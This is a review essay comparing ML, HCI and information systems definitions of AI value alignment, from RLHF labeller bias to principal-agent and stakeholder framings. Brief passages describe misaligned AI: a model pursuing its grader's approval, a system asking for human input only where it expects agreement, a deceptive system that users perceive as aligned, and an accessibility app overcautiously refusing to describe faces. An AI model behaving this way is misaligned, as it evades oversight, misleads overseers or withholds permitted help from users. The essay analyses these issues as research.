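A reward model learns from choices that people make in particular circumstances. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) uses this point to criticize training on human feedback. It draws on feminist epistemology, which studies how social position affects what people know and whose knowledge counts.

In their main example, a labeller compares two replies to a request for advice on stress, one offering practical steps and the other sympathy. She is under acute stress herself that day and chooses sympathy because she needs it. The dataset records her choice but not her state of mind, so the reward model treats the choice as a general preference for sympathy over advice.

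The example is imaginary, and one labeller's bad day would make little difference among thousands of comparisons. A circumstance that most labellers share but most users don't would matter more, because more data from the same labellers would reinforce its effect. Arzberger and colleagues report that about half of OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34, while 68% of the people who judged Anthropic's early assistant were white. In published projects of this kind, labellers agreed with one another only 63% to 77% of the time. Common quality checks, such as planting questions with a known answer, rely on there being one right answer.

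People who agree on a value may also need to apply it differently in different settings. Suppose a lender and a hospital both take fairness to mean doing the best they can for the worst-off. The lender should be especially careful about approving loans that people can't repay, because the debt could trap them. The hospital should worry more about telling sick people that they are well. An instruction to "be fair" is therefore not enough to determine whether a model should be more careful to avoid false positives or false negatives.

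Arzberger and colleagues want developers to record labellers' reasons and situations, and to ask real users about theirs after release, because developers can't reach those users while building the system. This could be expensive and intrusive. Arzberger and colleagues define a situation to include mood, religion, culture and a nearly infinite number of other factors, and a labeller may not want to tell an employer about most of them. They accept that groups of people have a lot in common and that developers needn't treat every situation separately, but developers would still have to choose which factors to record.

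ML researchers had noticed who was giving the feedback. Much of Arzberger and colleagues' evidence comes from ML papers. Ouyang and colleagues themselves published the figures on OpenAI's labellers, and Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the cooperative game, co-wrote a paper on hidden circumstances that affect people's choices. *What are human values* argues that training on comparisons from a small set of paid labellers has "low legitimacy". In *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, a 2024 talk at NeurIPS, Kirk presented PRISM, a dataset that links ratings of AI answers to detailed information about the raters, who came from 75 countries.

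Better samples of labellers and users still leave out people who are neither. PRISM can show that people in two countries want different answers from a chatbot, but it was not designed to find out what rejected applicants think of a hiring program. To learn that, a developer would have to recruit them. The HCI idea of an indirect stakeholder, someone affected by a system without using it, helps developers identify people whom a larger dataset of labellers and users would miss.

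Developers can also overlook people by concentrating on a single value. *Beyond Safety* (Fiannaca, 2022), a Google position paper for a NeurIPS workshop, argues that a focus on preventing harm is critical but can crowd out other things that stakeholders value. The argument draws on work with disability communities on AI accessibility tools, where safety sometimes conflicted with other values. Suppose an app that describes photographs to blind people refuses to describe faces, to protect strangers' privacy. Blind users then can't find out whether someone in the picture is smiling, which a sighted person can see at a glance.

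Askell and colleagues' ML definition has three criteria, which allow for a conflict like this one, between helpfulness and harmlessness. But sighted labellers comparing a refusal with a description might think the refusal made little difference to the user, and the usual procedure may not include anyone who knows how serious the problem is.

Jessica Hullman compares what HCI researchers could offer here to the work of a consulting statistician. A client may want a clever technique for a messy dataset, when the most useful advice is to collect different data. Hullman's example is a project to display disease outbreak data for global health experts. The designers expected to show uncertainty as numbers, but learned that the experts were more concerned about differences in data quality from place to place, which only the experts knew about. Asking a labeller to choose between two charts could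 not have revealed this concern.

According to Hullman, ML researchers can probably work out for themselves how to design a comparison task or how many questions to ask each labeller, and where they need help, psychophysics or decision science may be more relevant than HCI. Hullman doesn't blame them for going ahead alone, but thinks the HCI criticism is valid for the broader goal of fitting models to human values, and that taking it seriously could mean rethinking almost everything about models that people use.

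The advice that follows is mostly for HCI researchers. Anyone who hopes to change another field should first learn it well enough to make concrete suggestions. Hullman, who was reading ML papers much of the time, recommends that HCI researchers become ML researchers for a while. Fiannaca took a small step in that direction by choosing a NeurIPS workshop. The advice is practical, but it leaves the work to the side with less money and influence, and it won't help a patient or a job applicant who has no field to represent them.

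A reader who commented on the post raised the opposite objection, asking how a better interface would help if a powerful system contained a component with a harmful goal and was clever enough to manipulate people. Hullman replied that HCI covers far more than interfaces, but agreed that it would not solve many of the specific problems that ML researchers call alignment. The experiments on reward-seeking support that concession, because an interview can show that users want honesty, but researchers need a different kind of test to find out why a model is honest.

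HCI researchers have begun to study what people do about a model's values while using it. Participants in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) described roles that ranged from adjusting the model's behaviour to deliberately not engaging with it. ML researchers can easily miss people who choose not to engage, because someone who has stopped asking a chatbot about her health leaves no comparisons to learn from.

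### One human, or a whole company

Formal definitions of ML safety usually refer to "the human" or "the user". Kirk says early alignment research made restrictive assumptions about people even in the simple setting of one person operating one system. In a company, the people who give an AI system its instructions have different aims and powers.

Suppose that three departments score two possible shortlists from the hiring program out of 10. These numbers are invented.

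| | Recruiters | Managers | Lawyers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Shortlist B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 |

A system that maximised the average would choose A. But the lawyers gave A a 1 because they think it breaks equality law, and in most companies they could block it. Averaging gives them a third of the say instead of a veto. If the designers raised the lawyers' weight to 40%, B would win by 5.7 to 5.5, but the lawyers would then also have 40% of the say on which applicants seem friendly. No set of weights would reproduce the company's actual rule, which is that lawyers decide whether a shortlist is legal and other people decide whether it is good.

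Some ML researchers have looked well beyond aligning a model with one person. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a contract between a principal, who sets the reward, and an agent, the language model. Like most real contracts, it is incomplete, because nobody can specify in advance what should happen in every case. People handle incomplete contracts through social norms, markets and courts. The paper suggests that developers borrow from all three, including economic methods for combining a group's interests and legal rules for regulating a model from outside.

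This is close to what IS researchers study, and it shows that ML researchers have not ignored institutions. But the basic model still has one principal, "a user or developer". If a hospital's managers, doctors and lawyers all give instructions to the same assistant, someone has to decide whose contract it is before applying the theory.

OpenAI's chain of command goes further in one respect, since it ranks the company, developers and users instead of averaging their wishes. It could stop a recruiter from overriding an instruction the employer gave as the developer of the hiring program. But it wouldn't settle a disagreement among people at the employer about what that instruction should be.

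*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) calls on developers to confront the question of who controls an approach to alignment. It also acknowledges that HCI and AI safety researchers had struggled with the components of RLHF before the method itself appeared in 2017. Askell and colleagues doubt that any AI could be maximally aligned with two people. Together, these papers suggest that ML researchers recognize that AI must deal with more than one human. The founding definitions assumed a single human to simplify the problem, and later work has relaxed that assumption mainly by adding people with different preferences.

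The ML work considered here gives less attention to divided responsibility. A voting rule can combine the views of recruiters and managers, but it doesn't determine who must explain a bad ranking to a court. Grote, Parker and Crowston's theory deals with that question. The cooperative game has no counterpart to it, since the human and the robot share a reward and so have no reason to blame each other.

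HCI researchers did study organisations, including those that build AI. *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023) examines how AI practitioners struggle to work out responsible-AI values together. It builds on Katie Shilton's idea of "value levers", activities that start a conversation about values during ordinary technical work. For example, a team deciding how long to store job applications might be asked to imagine an applicant who wants hers deleted. Such a conversation takes little effort to start and can make slow, awkward discussions easier.

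Winkler and Spiekermann found only one structured and reproducible way of handling value tensions in their 17 projects, and it also came from inside a company. Jessica Miller and others used this method, called value dams and flows, in 2007 to design software for sharing knowledge at a corporation. Designers drop whatever some stakeholders strongly oppose (the dams) and favour what many like (the flows), as in Zhu and colleagues' Wikipedia project. In the shortlist example, the lawyers' score of 1 would act as a dam and block A, which is closer to how a company works than averaging the scores. But the method would give the same power to a manager who strongly opposed hiring anyone over 50.

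Value-sensitive design therefore needs to specify who is entitled to block what, as other researchers have argued. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* treats power as a challenge that the method has yet to address when many parties share control over a technology. van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), writing about governments that build data-sharing rules into their technical systems, doubt that the method can justify a binding decision made before a system goes into use, when citizens disagree about values and a public body has to answer for the result. Even if a design team looks for a compromise, an official may still have to defend one choice to the people who lost.

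### People outside the firm

Information systems researchers have studied conflicting aims and divided responsibility for longer than HCI or machine learning researchers, but much of their work does not extend beyond the organisation. No published review appears to measure how often this happens, so the evidence comes from individual papers. For example, Henderson and Venkatraman treat customers only as a market, and Ghasemaghaei surveyed employees but no job applicants.

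*Value-sensitive Action Design Research*, by Gebken, Jacobs and colleagues, describes a related gap in action design research, a method in which academics build a system with an organisation and study what happens. According to the paper, the existing guidance had no way to bring values into the design proactively, although researchers who use the method want their work to benefit organisations or society. The paper proposes adding value-sensitive design to the method, so that readers can trace a design decision back to the values behind it.

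IS researchers may still have encountered work on people outside the firm. Friedman, Kahn and Borning's 2006 chapter, with its account of indirect stakeholders, appeared in a book on HCI in management information systems. Of the 17 complete projects that Winkler and Spiekermann found, four were papers at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, where many IS researchers present their work, including the study of cookies. Another, on tools for protecting privacy in web browsers, appeared in *Decision Support Systems*, an IS journal, in 2012. Winkler and Spiekermann work at an institute for information systems in Vienna.

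So the idea was available where IS researchers read and publish, and a few of them used it. Han and Nikou did not cite it in 2021, but that is better evidence about their paper than about the whole discipline. The recent European conference paper on LinkedIn users' complaints also extends beyond the firm.

Value-sensitive design researchers have rarely explained how they decide who counts as a stakeholder, which makes the idea harder to borrow. Only three of the 17 projects gave a specific or reproducible method. One held a brainstorming session, another combined published research with interviews, and the third identified stakeholders by the roles they would have in relation to the technology. Cociancig and Heuer found the same vagueness in the later AI studies. An IS researcher studying the hiring program could learn from this work to include rejected applicants, but would find little agreed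 guidance on whether to include their families, the people who never applied because they had heard about the program, or the rival firms that hired them instead.

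## Proposals for a common definition

Several researchers have proposed definitions of alignment that more than one community could use. A good common definition would still let ML researchers show that a system has learned the wrong goal, HCI researchers find out whom a design affects and what those people care about, and IS researchers work out who may decide and who is accountable for the result. No proposal so far supports all three.

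### Friedman meets Christian

On 16 December 2021 Batya Friedman joined an online panel on alignment with Brian Christian, journalist and author of *The Alignment Problem*. More than 50 researchers, policymakers and people from industry attended, according to the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Session with Batya Friedman* (2023). The announcement, PhilEvents' *Value Sensitive Design and the Future of Value Alignment in AI* (2021), suggested that Friedman's method might be a practical way to align AI. It also pointed out that philosophers still disagree about what values are and how anyone can know them.

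The panel had about 20 minutes for each of three propositions:

- Value-sensitive design implies a clear concept of value that could serve as the target of alignment.
- Adopting value-sensitive design would solve the main practical difficulty of fitting value alignment into existing engineering work.
- There is no reliable measure of whether anyone has successfully aligned a given AI technology with a value.

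The published accounts include these propositions but not the panellists' answers. Later evidence counts most against the claim about engineering work, because few projects have explained how they chose their stakeholders or turned values into requirements. The claim about measurement has held up better.

Contact between the two groups continued in April 2023, when Christian gave an opening keynote at a workshop on human values hosted by Delft University of Technology (CHAI, *Keynote at The Value Connection workshop*, 2023). CHAI is the Berkeley centre for AI safety research that Russell founded. Business-school research had no obvious part in either event. The other two panellists at the 2021 event were a philosopher and the president of an AI observatory.

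### Two-way alignment

Shen and colleagues based the broadest definition on their literature review. Their "bidirectional human-AI alignment" combines two processes. *Aligning AI to humans* means training, steering and customising a system according to what people specify. *Aligning humans to AI* means helping people to understand AI, criticise it, work with it and adapt to it. "Humans" includes people who never use a system but may be affected by it.

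In the coffee example, the assistant would learn that the woman likes dark roast and needs a week's supply. She would learn that it takes "cheapest" literally and that she should check the quantity before approving an order.

The review also compares how the communities collect and use feedback. Researchers in ML and language processing mostly collect numbers and text, and rely mainly on ratings and rankings to build training data. HCI researchers use a wider range of signals, including sketches, gestures and a person's location, and usually collect them while someone is using a finished model. ML researchers typically turn feedback into training data, while HCI researchers analyse it to understand how people behave.

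Someone who sketches the kitchen she wants can show that the table must be near the window. Choosing between two finished plans won't reveal this if neither puts the table there. However, such choices fit directly into the comparison formula, and there is no equally simple way to turn a large number of sketches into a reward. Shen and colleagues list training on unstructured material like sketches as future work.

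The next year, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) took their argument to an ML audience in *Position*, a paper in the NeurIPS position paper track. They call on researchers to say explicitly what they mean by "alignment" and to treat it as a relationship in which both sides change.

Researchers in both fields have taken up the idea. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), an HCI paper, connects it with "criteria drift", in which people change their standards as they see more of a model's output. For example, a recruiter might ask the hiring program for short reasons, rate ten of them, and then decide she would rather have evidence. A reward model trained on those ten ratings would still score reasons by her old standard.

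*Co-Alignment* (2025) tested mutual adaptation as an ML method. It reports a 46% improvement in how well the two partners worked together and a 23% gain in robustness under unfamiliar conditions. The "human" partners were surrogates, not people, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a person would do. The paper also raises the question of how far an AI system should be allowed to shape human behaviour. Its method caps this influence mathematically, at a level that someone still has to choose.

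The main weakness of Shen and colleagues' two-way definition is that it has no rule for who should adapt to whom. Suppose the woman and her assistant agree on 60 of 100 coffee orders this year and 90 of 100 next year. The assistant may have learned her taste, or she may have stopped caring what she drinks. ML researchers would want to tell these cases apart, but a measure of mutual agreement can't distinguish them. Shen and colleagues do want people to be able to criticise AI and intervene, which suggests that they would be unhappy with the second case.

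The definition includes interaction and the people outside that interaction, both of which come from HCI. It takes less from IS research because it does not cover who has the authority to instruct a system or who is accountable for it.

### Alignment as a continuing process

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, also started from a literature review. They searched Scopus for English-language papers tagged as computer science and published up to November 2023, and found 734. They kept 128 after screening and added 44 from the reference lists of those papers, for a total of 172.

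One person labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 papers, then in the full text of 85. The coder created the labels while reading and grouped them into six themes: the reasons for studying alignment, its difficulties, values themselves, how people and machines reason, how they work together, and how to design and build aligned systems.

McKinlay and colleagues use these themes to define value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". The process is meant to express abstract values and put them into effect in different settings. It must also manage the cognitive limits of both people and machines, and conflicting demands from groups that hold different values.

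One proposal divides the alignment process into two stages. In *identification and operationalisation*, people express their values, reconcile conflicting ones, and turn them into something a system can act on. In *calibration*, they check the system's behaviour, give feedback and correct it. If calibration reveals that the designers misunderstood a value or forgot a stakeholder, the process returns to the first stage.

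Calibration is necessary because values change, and at very different speeds. A care robot may need different priorities with a patient than with a nurse, so it might have to switch as it moves between rooms. If a social media user who wanted entertainment decides to protect her mental health, a recommendation system that keeps entertaining her is no longer aligned. Whole societies can change their minds over centuries, as many did about duelling to defend one's honour.

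This definition suits systems that keep learning and gives HCI researchers a clear role. McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers had neglected calibration and mostly tested their methods with simulations or theoretical proofs. They think HCI could be critical in finding out whether people feel that a system is aligned, and they call for case studies of value-sensitive design.

They also call alignment two-way, but they worry more than Shen and colleagues that using AI might lead people away from their own ideals. They therefore recommend checking the values of both people and machines. For example, a check might show that the woman had given up on good coffee.

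The review's selection of papers limits how well its definition can unify the fields. Including only papers tagged as computer science would have excluded most management research, and the second round of screening removed papers that were mainly about governing AI or about a single value. Much information systems research and many studies of privacy or fairness would therefore have been left out of the full coding. Only one person coded the papers, so it is unclear whether another reader would have found the same themes.

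Defining alignment as a process also makes it harder to say that a system has failed. A company could consult applicants every month, adjust the hiring program each time, and still reject older people unfairly. The company would be following a process that aims at alignment, but ML researchers would reasonably want to call the program misaligned. McKinlay and colleagues discuss evaluation and reaching an "aligned state", but the process doesn't supply the standard they need to recognise that state.

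One proposal allows for some misalignment, because no system will be aligned with everyone. An image generator whose style some people dislike does them little harm, and they can use another one, but a system that leads to harsher prison sentences for one group is unacceptable. This distinction is sensible, although, as the proposal notes, deciding which misalignments to accept is itself a judgement about values.

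### A garage and its mechanic

Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the *principal*, hands a task to another, the *agent*, who has different aims or information. Suppose a garage pays its mechanic £30 for each repair. Ten cars come in one day and four need work. An honest mechanic earns £120, while one who tells all ten customers they need a repair earns £300. The owner can count the repairs but can't tell whether each was necessary.

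If she could check every diagnosis for free, she would pay only for necessary repairs and the mechanic would earn nothing by lying. Since she can't, she might do better to pay a fixed £150 a day. The mechanic then has less reason to work fast but no reason to invent faults. Rewarding the easily measured part of a job can damage the parts that are hard to measure.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this reasoning to reward functions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell had worked on the cooperative game, and Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics. A contract that set the right payment for every action in every situation would align the mechanic with the owner. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify every fact. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are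 incomplete for similar reasons, so errors in them are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Human contracts work despite their gaps because institutions fill them. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

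A rule about vases wouldn't be enough, because the vase may not matter if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but may matter a great deal if the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to consult a community's norms and institutions, as the woman carrying the boxes does, instead of having one set of norms built in.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the analogy is limited, because the mechanic comes to work already wanting money, while an AI system gets its goal from its designers. But once a system has been trained on a faulty reward, its goal can conflict with its designers' goal, much as the mechanic's conflicts with the owner's. Economists' methods for drawing out hidden information might then help. For example, a misaligned system loses more than an aligned one when people overrule it, so a system's willingness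 to ask for their input could be a sign of alignment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, however, that a system could ask only about decisions where it expects people to agree with it.

Their definition counts an AI system as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans", who include its designer, its users and others it affects. This makes unfair hiring decisions alignment failures, whereas *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had treated fairness as a separate subject. The definition thus keeps the objective from ML and adds the institutions that IS researchers study. It lacks HCI's way of finding out who the relevant humans are and what they care about, and it can't settle disagreements among them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that any coherent measure of a society's welfare requires collective judgements about values, which will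 leave some people's values unsatisfied.

LaCroix develops the principal-agent idea into a definition with three axes. Misalignment can come from the *objectives* a system pursues, from gaps in *information* between people and the system, or from conflict among the *principals* themselves. Improving alignment on one axis does not necessarily improve it on the others. For instance, if the hiring program's developers invite more groups to set its goals, they may find it harder to write any objective.

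Missing information can cause trouble even when everyone wants the same thing. An honest mechanic might replace a clutch because he doesn't know that the customer plans to scrap the car next week. The hiring program's objective might be wrong because it copies past recruitment, the recruiters might be unable to see how the program ranks people, and the employer and applicants might want different results.

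LaCroix also expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a wider variety of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it had a narrow, well-defined target and few people with a direct stake in it. A general-purpose chatbot is at the other extreme. LaCroix offers this as a hypothesis about how the three axes interact.

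LaCroix's definition is probably the broadest proposed so far. It includes the faulty objectives studied in machine learning, the affected outsiders studied in HCI, and the authority and oversight studied in information systems research. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem, to be managed through regulators, auditors, public consultation and other institutions.

But the framework fits some of these concerns awkwardly. In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task. LaCroix also counts people affected by a system among its principals, even if, like a rejected applicant, they delegated nothing. This includes applicants in the definition but obscures how little power they have, since they can't change the program's instructions or stop using it.

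A similar problem arises with models that learn an unintended goal. LaCroix places this mainly on the information axis, because developers can't see what a model has learned. But if they could look inside a reward-seeking model and confirm that it was pursuing its grader's approval, they would have the missing information and the model would still have the wrong goal. LaCroix's objectives axis covers the formal target that developers write down, which might be correct. ML researchers would need to expand that axis to include the goal that the model actually learned.

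LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure misalignment when the goal is sufficiently complex, because anyone who had such a measure could use it to write a better objective. This seems too strong. Testing the program with pairs of applications that differ only in age could show that it was unfair to older people, even though the test would not measure everything applicants care about.

### A different answer for each stakeholder

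*Smart but Not Moral?* (Ernst, Gutmann and colleagues, 2026), a short conference paper from information systems research, proposes defining moral alignment as a perceived match between the values in a system's decisions and a particular stakeholder's moral intuitions. Under this definition, the same system can be aligned with one person and misaligned with another.

They describe these intuitions using moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people base moral judgements on. The foundations include care, loyalty, authority, purity and two kinds of fairness, *equality* (treating people the same) and *proportionality* (rewarding merit). Suppose the hiring program ranks applicants strictly by test score. A manager who cares most about proportionality may think it fair, while a colleague who cares most about equality may object that only some applicants could afford coaching.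 They would disagree even if both understood exactly how the program worked.

Ernst and colleagues argue that no system can be morally aligned with every stakeholder, and that alignment with decision-makers will have a disproportionate effect. A recruiter who dislikes a recommendation can override it, but an applicant can't. Human oversight may therefore bring the recruiter's morals into a decision as well as catch the program's mistakes. Ernst and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred AI systems that matched their own predispositions. If that holds in hiring, a recruiter who is prejudiced against older applicants might consider a program with the same prejudice well aligned and leave its rankings unchanged.

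Ernst and colleagues' paper sets out a research agenda and has no results yet. They want researchers to vary who the stakeholders are, which moral values conflict, and how closely a system matches each person's values, then study how these affect trust and whether people accept decisions.

This definition keeps the IS interest in trust and authority, and it gives the variety of stakeholders as much weight as HCI does. It loses much of what ML researchers want to know, because everyone who dealt with a deceptive system could perceive it as aligned. It also works poorly for people who don't know that a program exists. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her has no perception of its values, though she may be the person it harmed most.

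### The case against one definition

All these proposals assume that the communities are talking about parts of one problem. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that the word "alignment" connects them much. In Ernesto Laclau's political theory, an empty signifier is a term with no fixed meaning, which different groups define in their own ways. Almost anyone can support "justice" or "the people", and whoever defines the term gains power from that support.

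"Alignment" is a vague term, according to Kirk and colleagues. Hardly anyone opposes aligning AI with human values, but researchers have used the word for matching people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, intentions, goals and norms of communication, and even for preventing far-future catastrophes. Developers have to be more specific when they collect data, because they must decide which behaviour counts and who gets to interpret it. Deciding which values to use then becomes a matter of deciding whose values to use.

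They propose that developers state two choices. The quality they ask labellers to judge can be *broad*, such as which answer is better, or *specific*, such as which is more honest. The definition can be *prescriptive*, with detailed guidelines that everyone must follow, or *descriptive*, with labellers using their own understanding. For the hiring program, the instructions might look like this:

| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
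|---|---|---|
| Broad | Choose the better shortlist, using the company's guide to what "better" means | Choose the shortlist you prefer |
| Specific | Choose the fairer shortlist, where "fair" means that age makes no difference | Choose the shortlist that seems fairer to you |

If two labellers disagree under prescriptive instructions, one of them has probably misread the guide. Under descriptive instructions, their disagreement may be the most interesting result, and a developer who averages their labels treats a difference in values as noise.

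Kirk and colleagues discuss datasets for language models, not the three communities, and they want researchers to use the word "alignment" more carefully, not to give it up. But their argument can be taken further. If the three communities' problems need different evidence and remedies, different names for them may be clearer. "Intent alignment" and "strategic alignment" are already such names.

Each community's definition of value alignment is specific enough that a hiring program could fail it and still meet another community's, so "empty" is not quite the right description. The term is ambiguous among the three definitions, and adding an adjective is often enough to show which one is meant.

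Separate names also have a drawback, because the subjects are related. A recruiter's trust should depend partly on what the program does, which depends partly on whom its developers consulted. Researchers who treated these as unrelated would be less likely to notice when, for example, trust rose while the program's rankings got worse. The shared term has already led some researchers, such as Terry and colleagues, to read outside their field.
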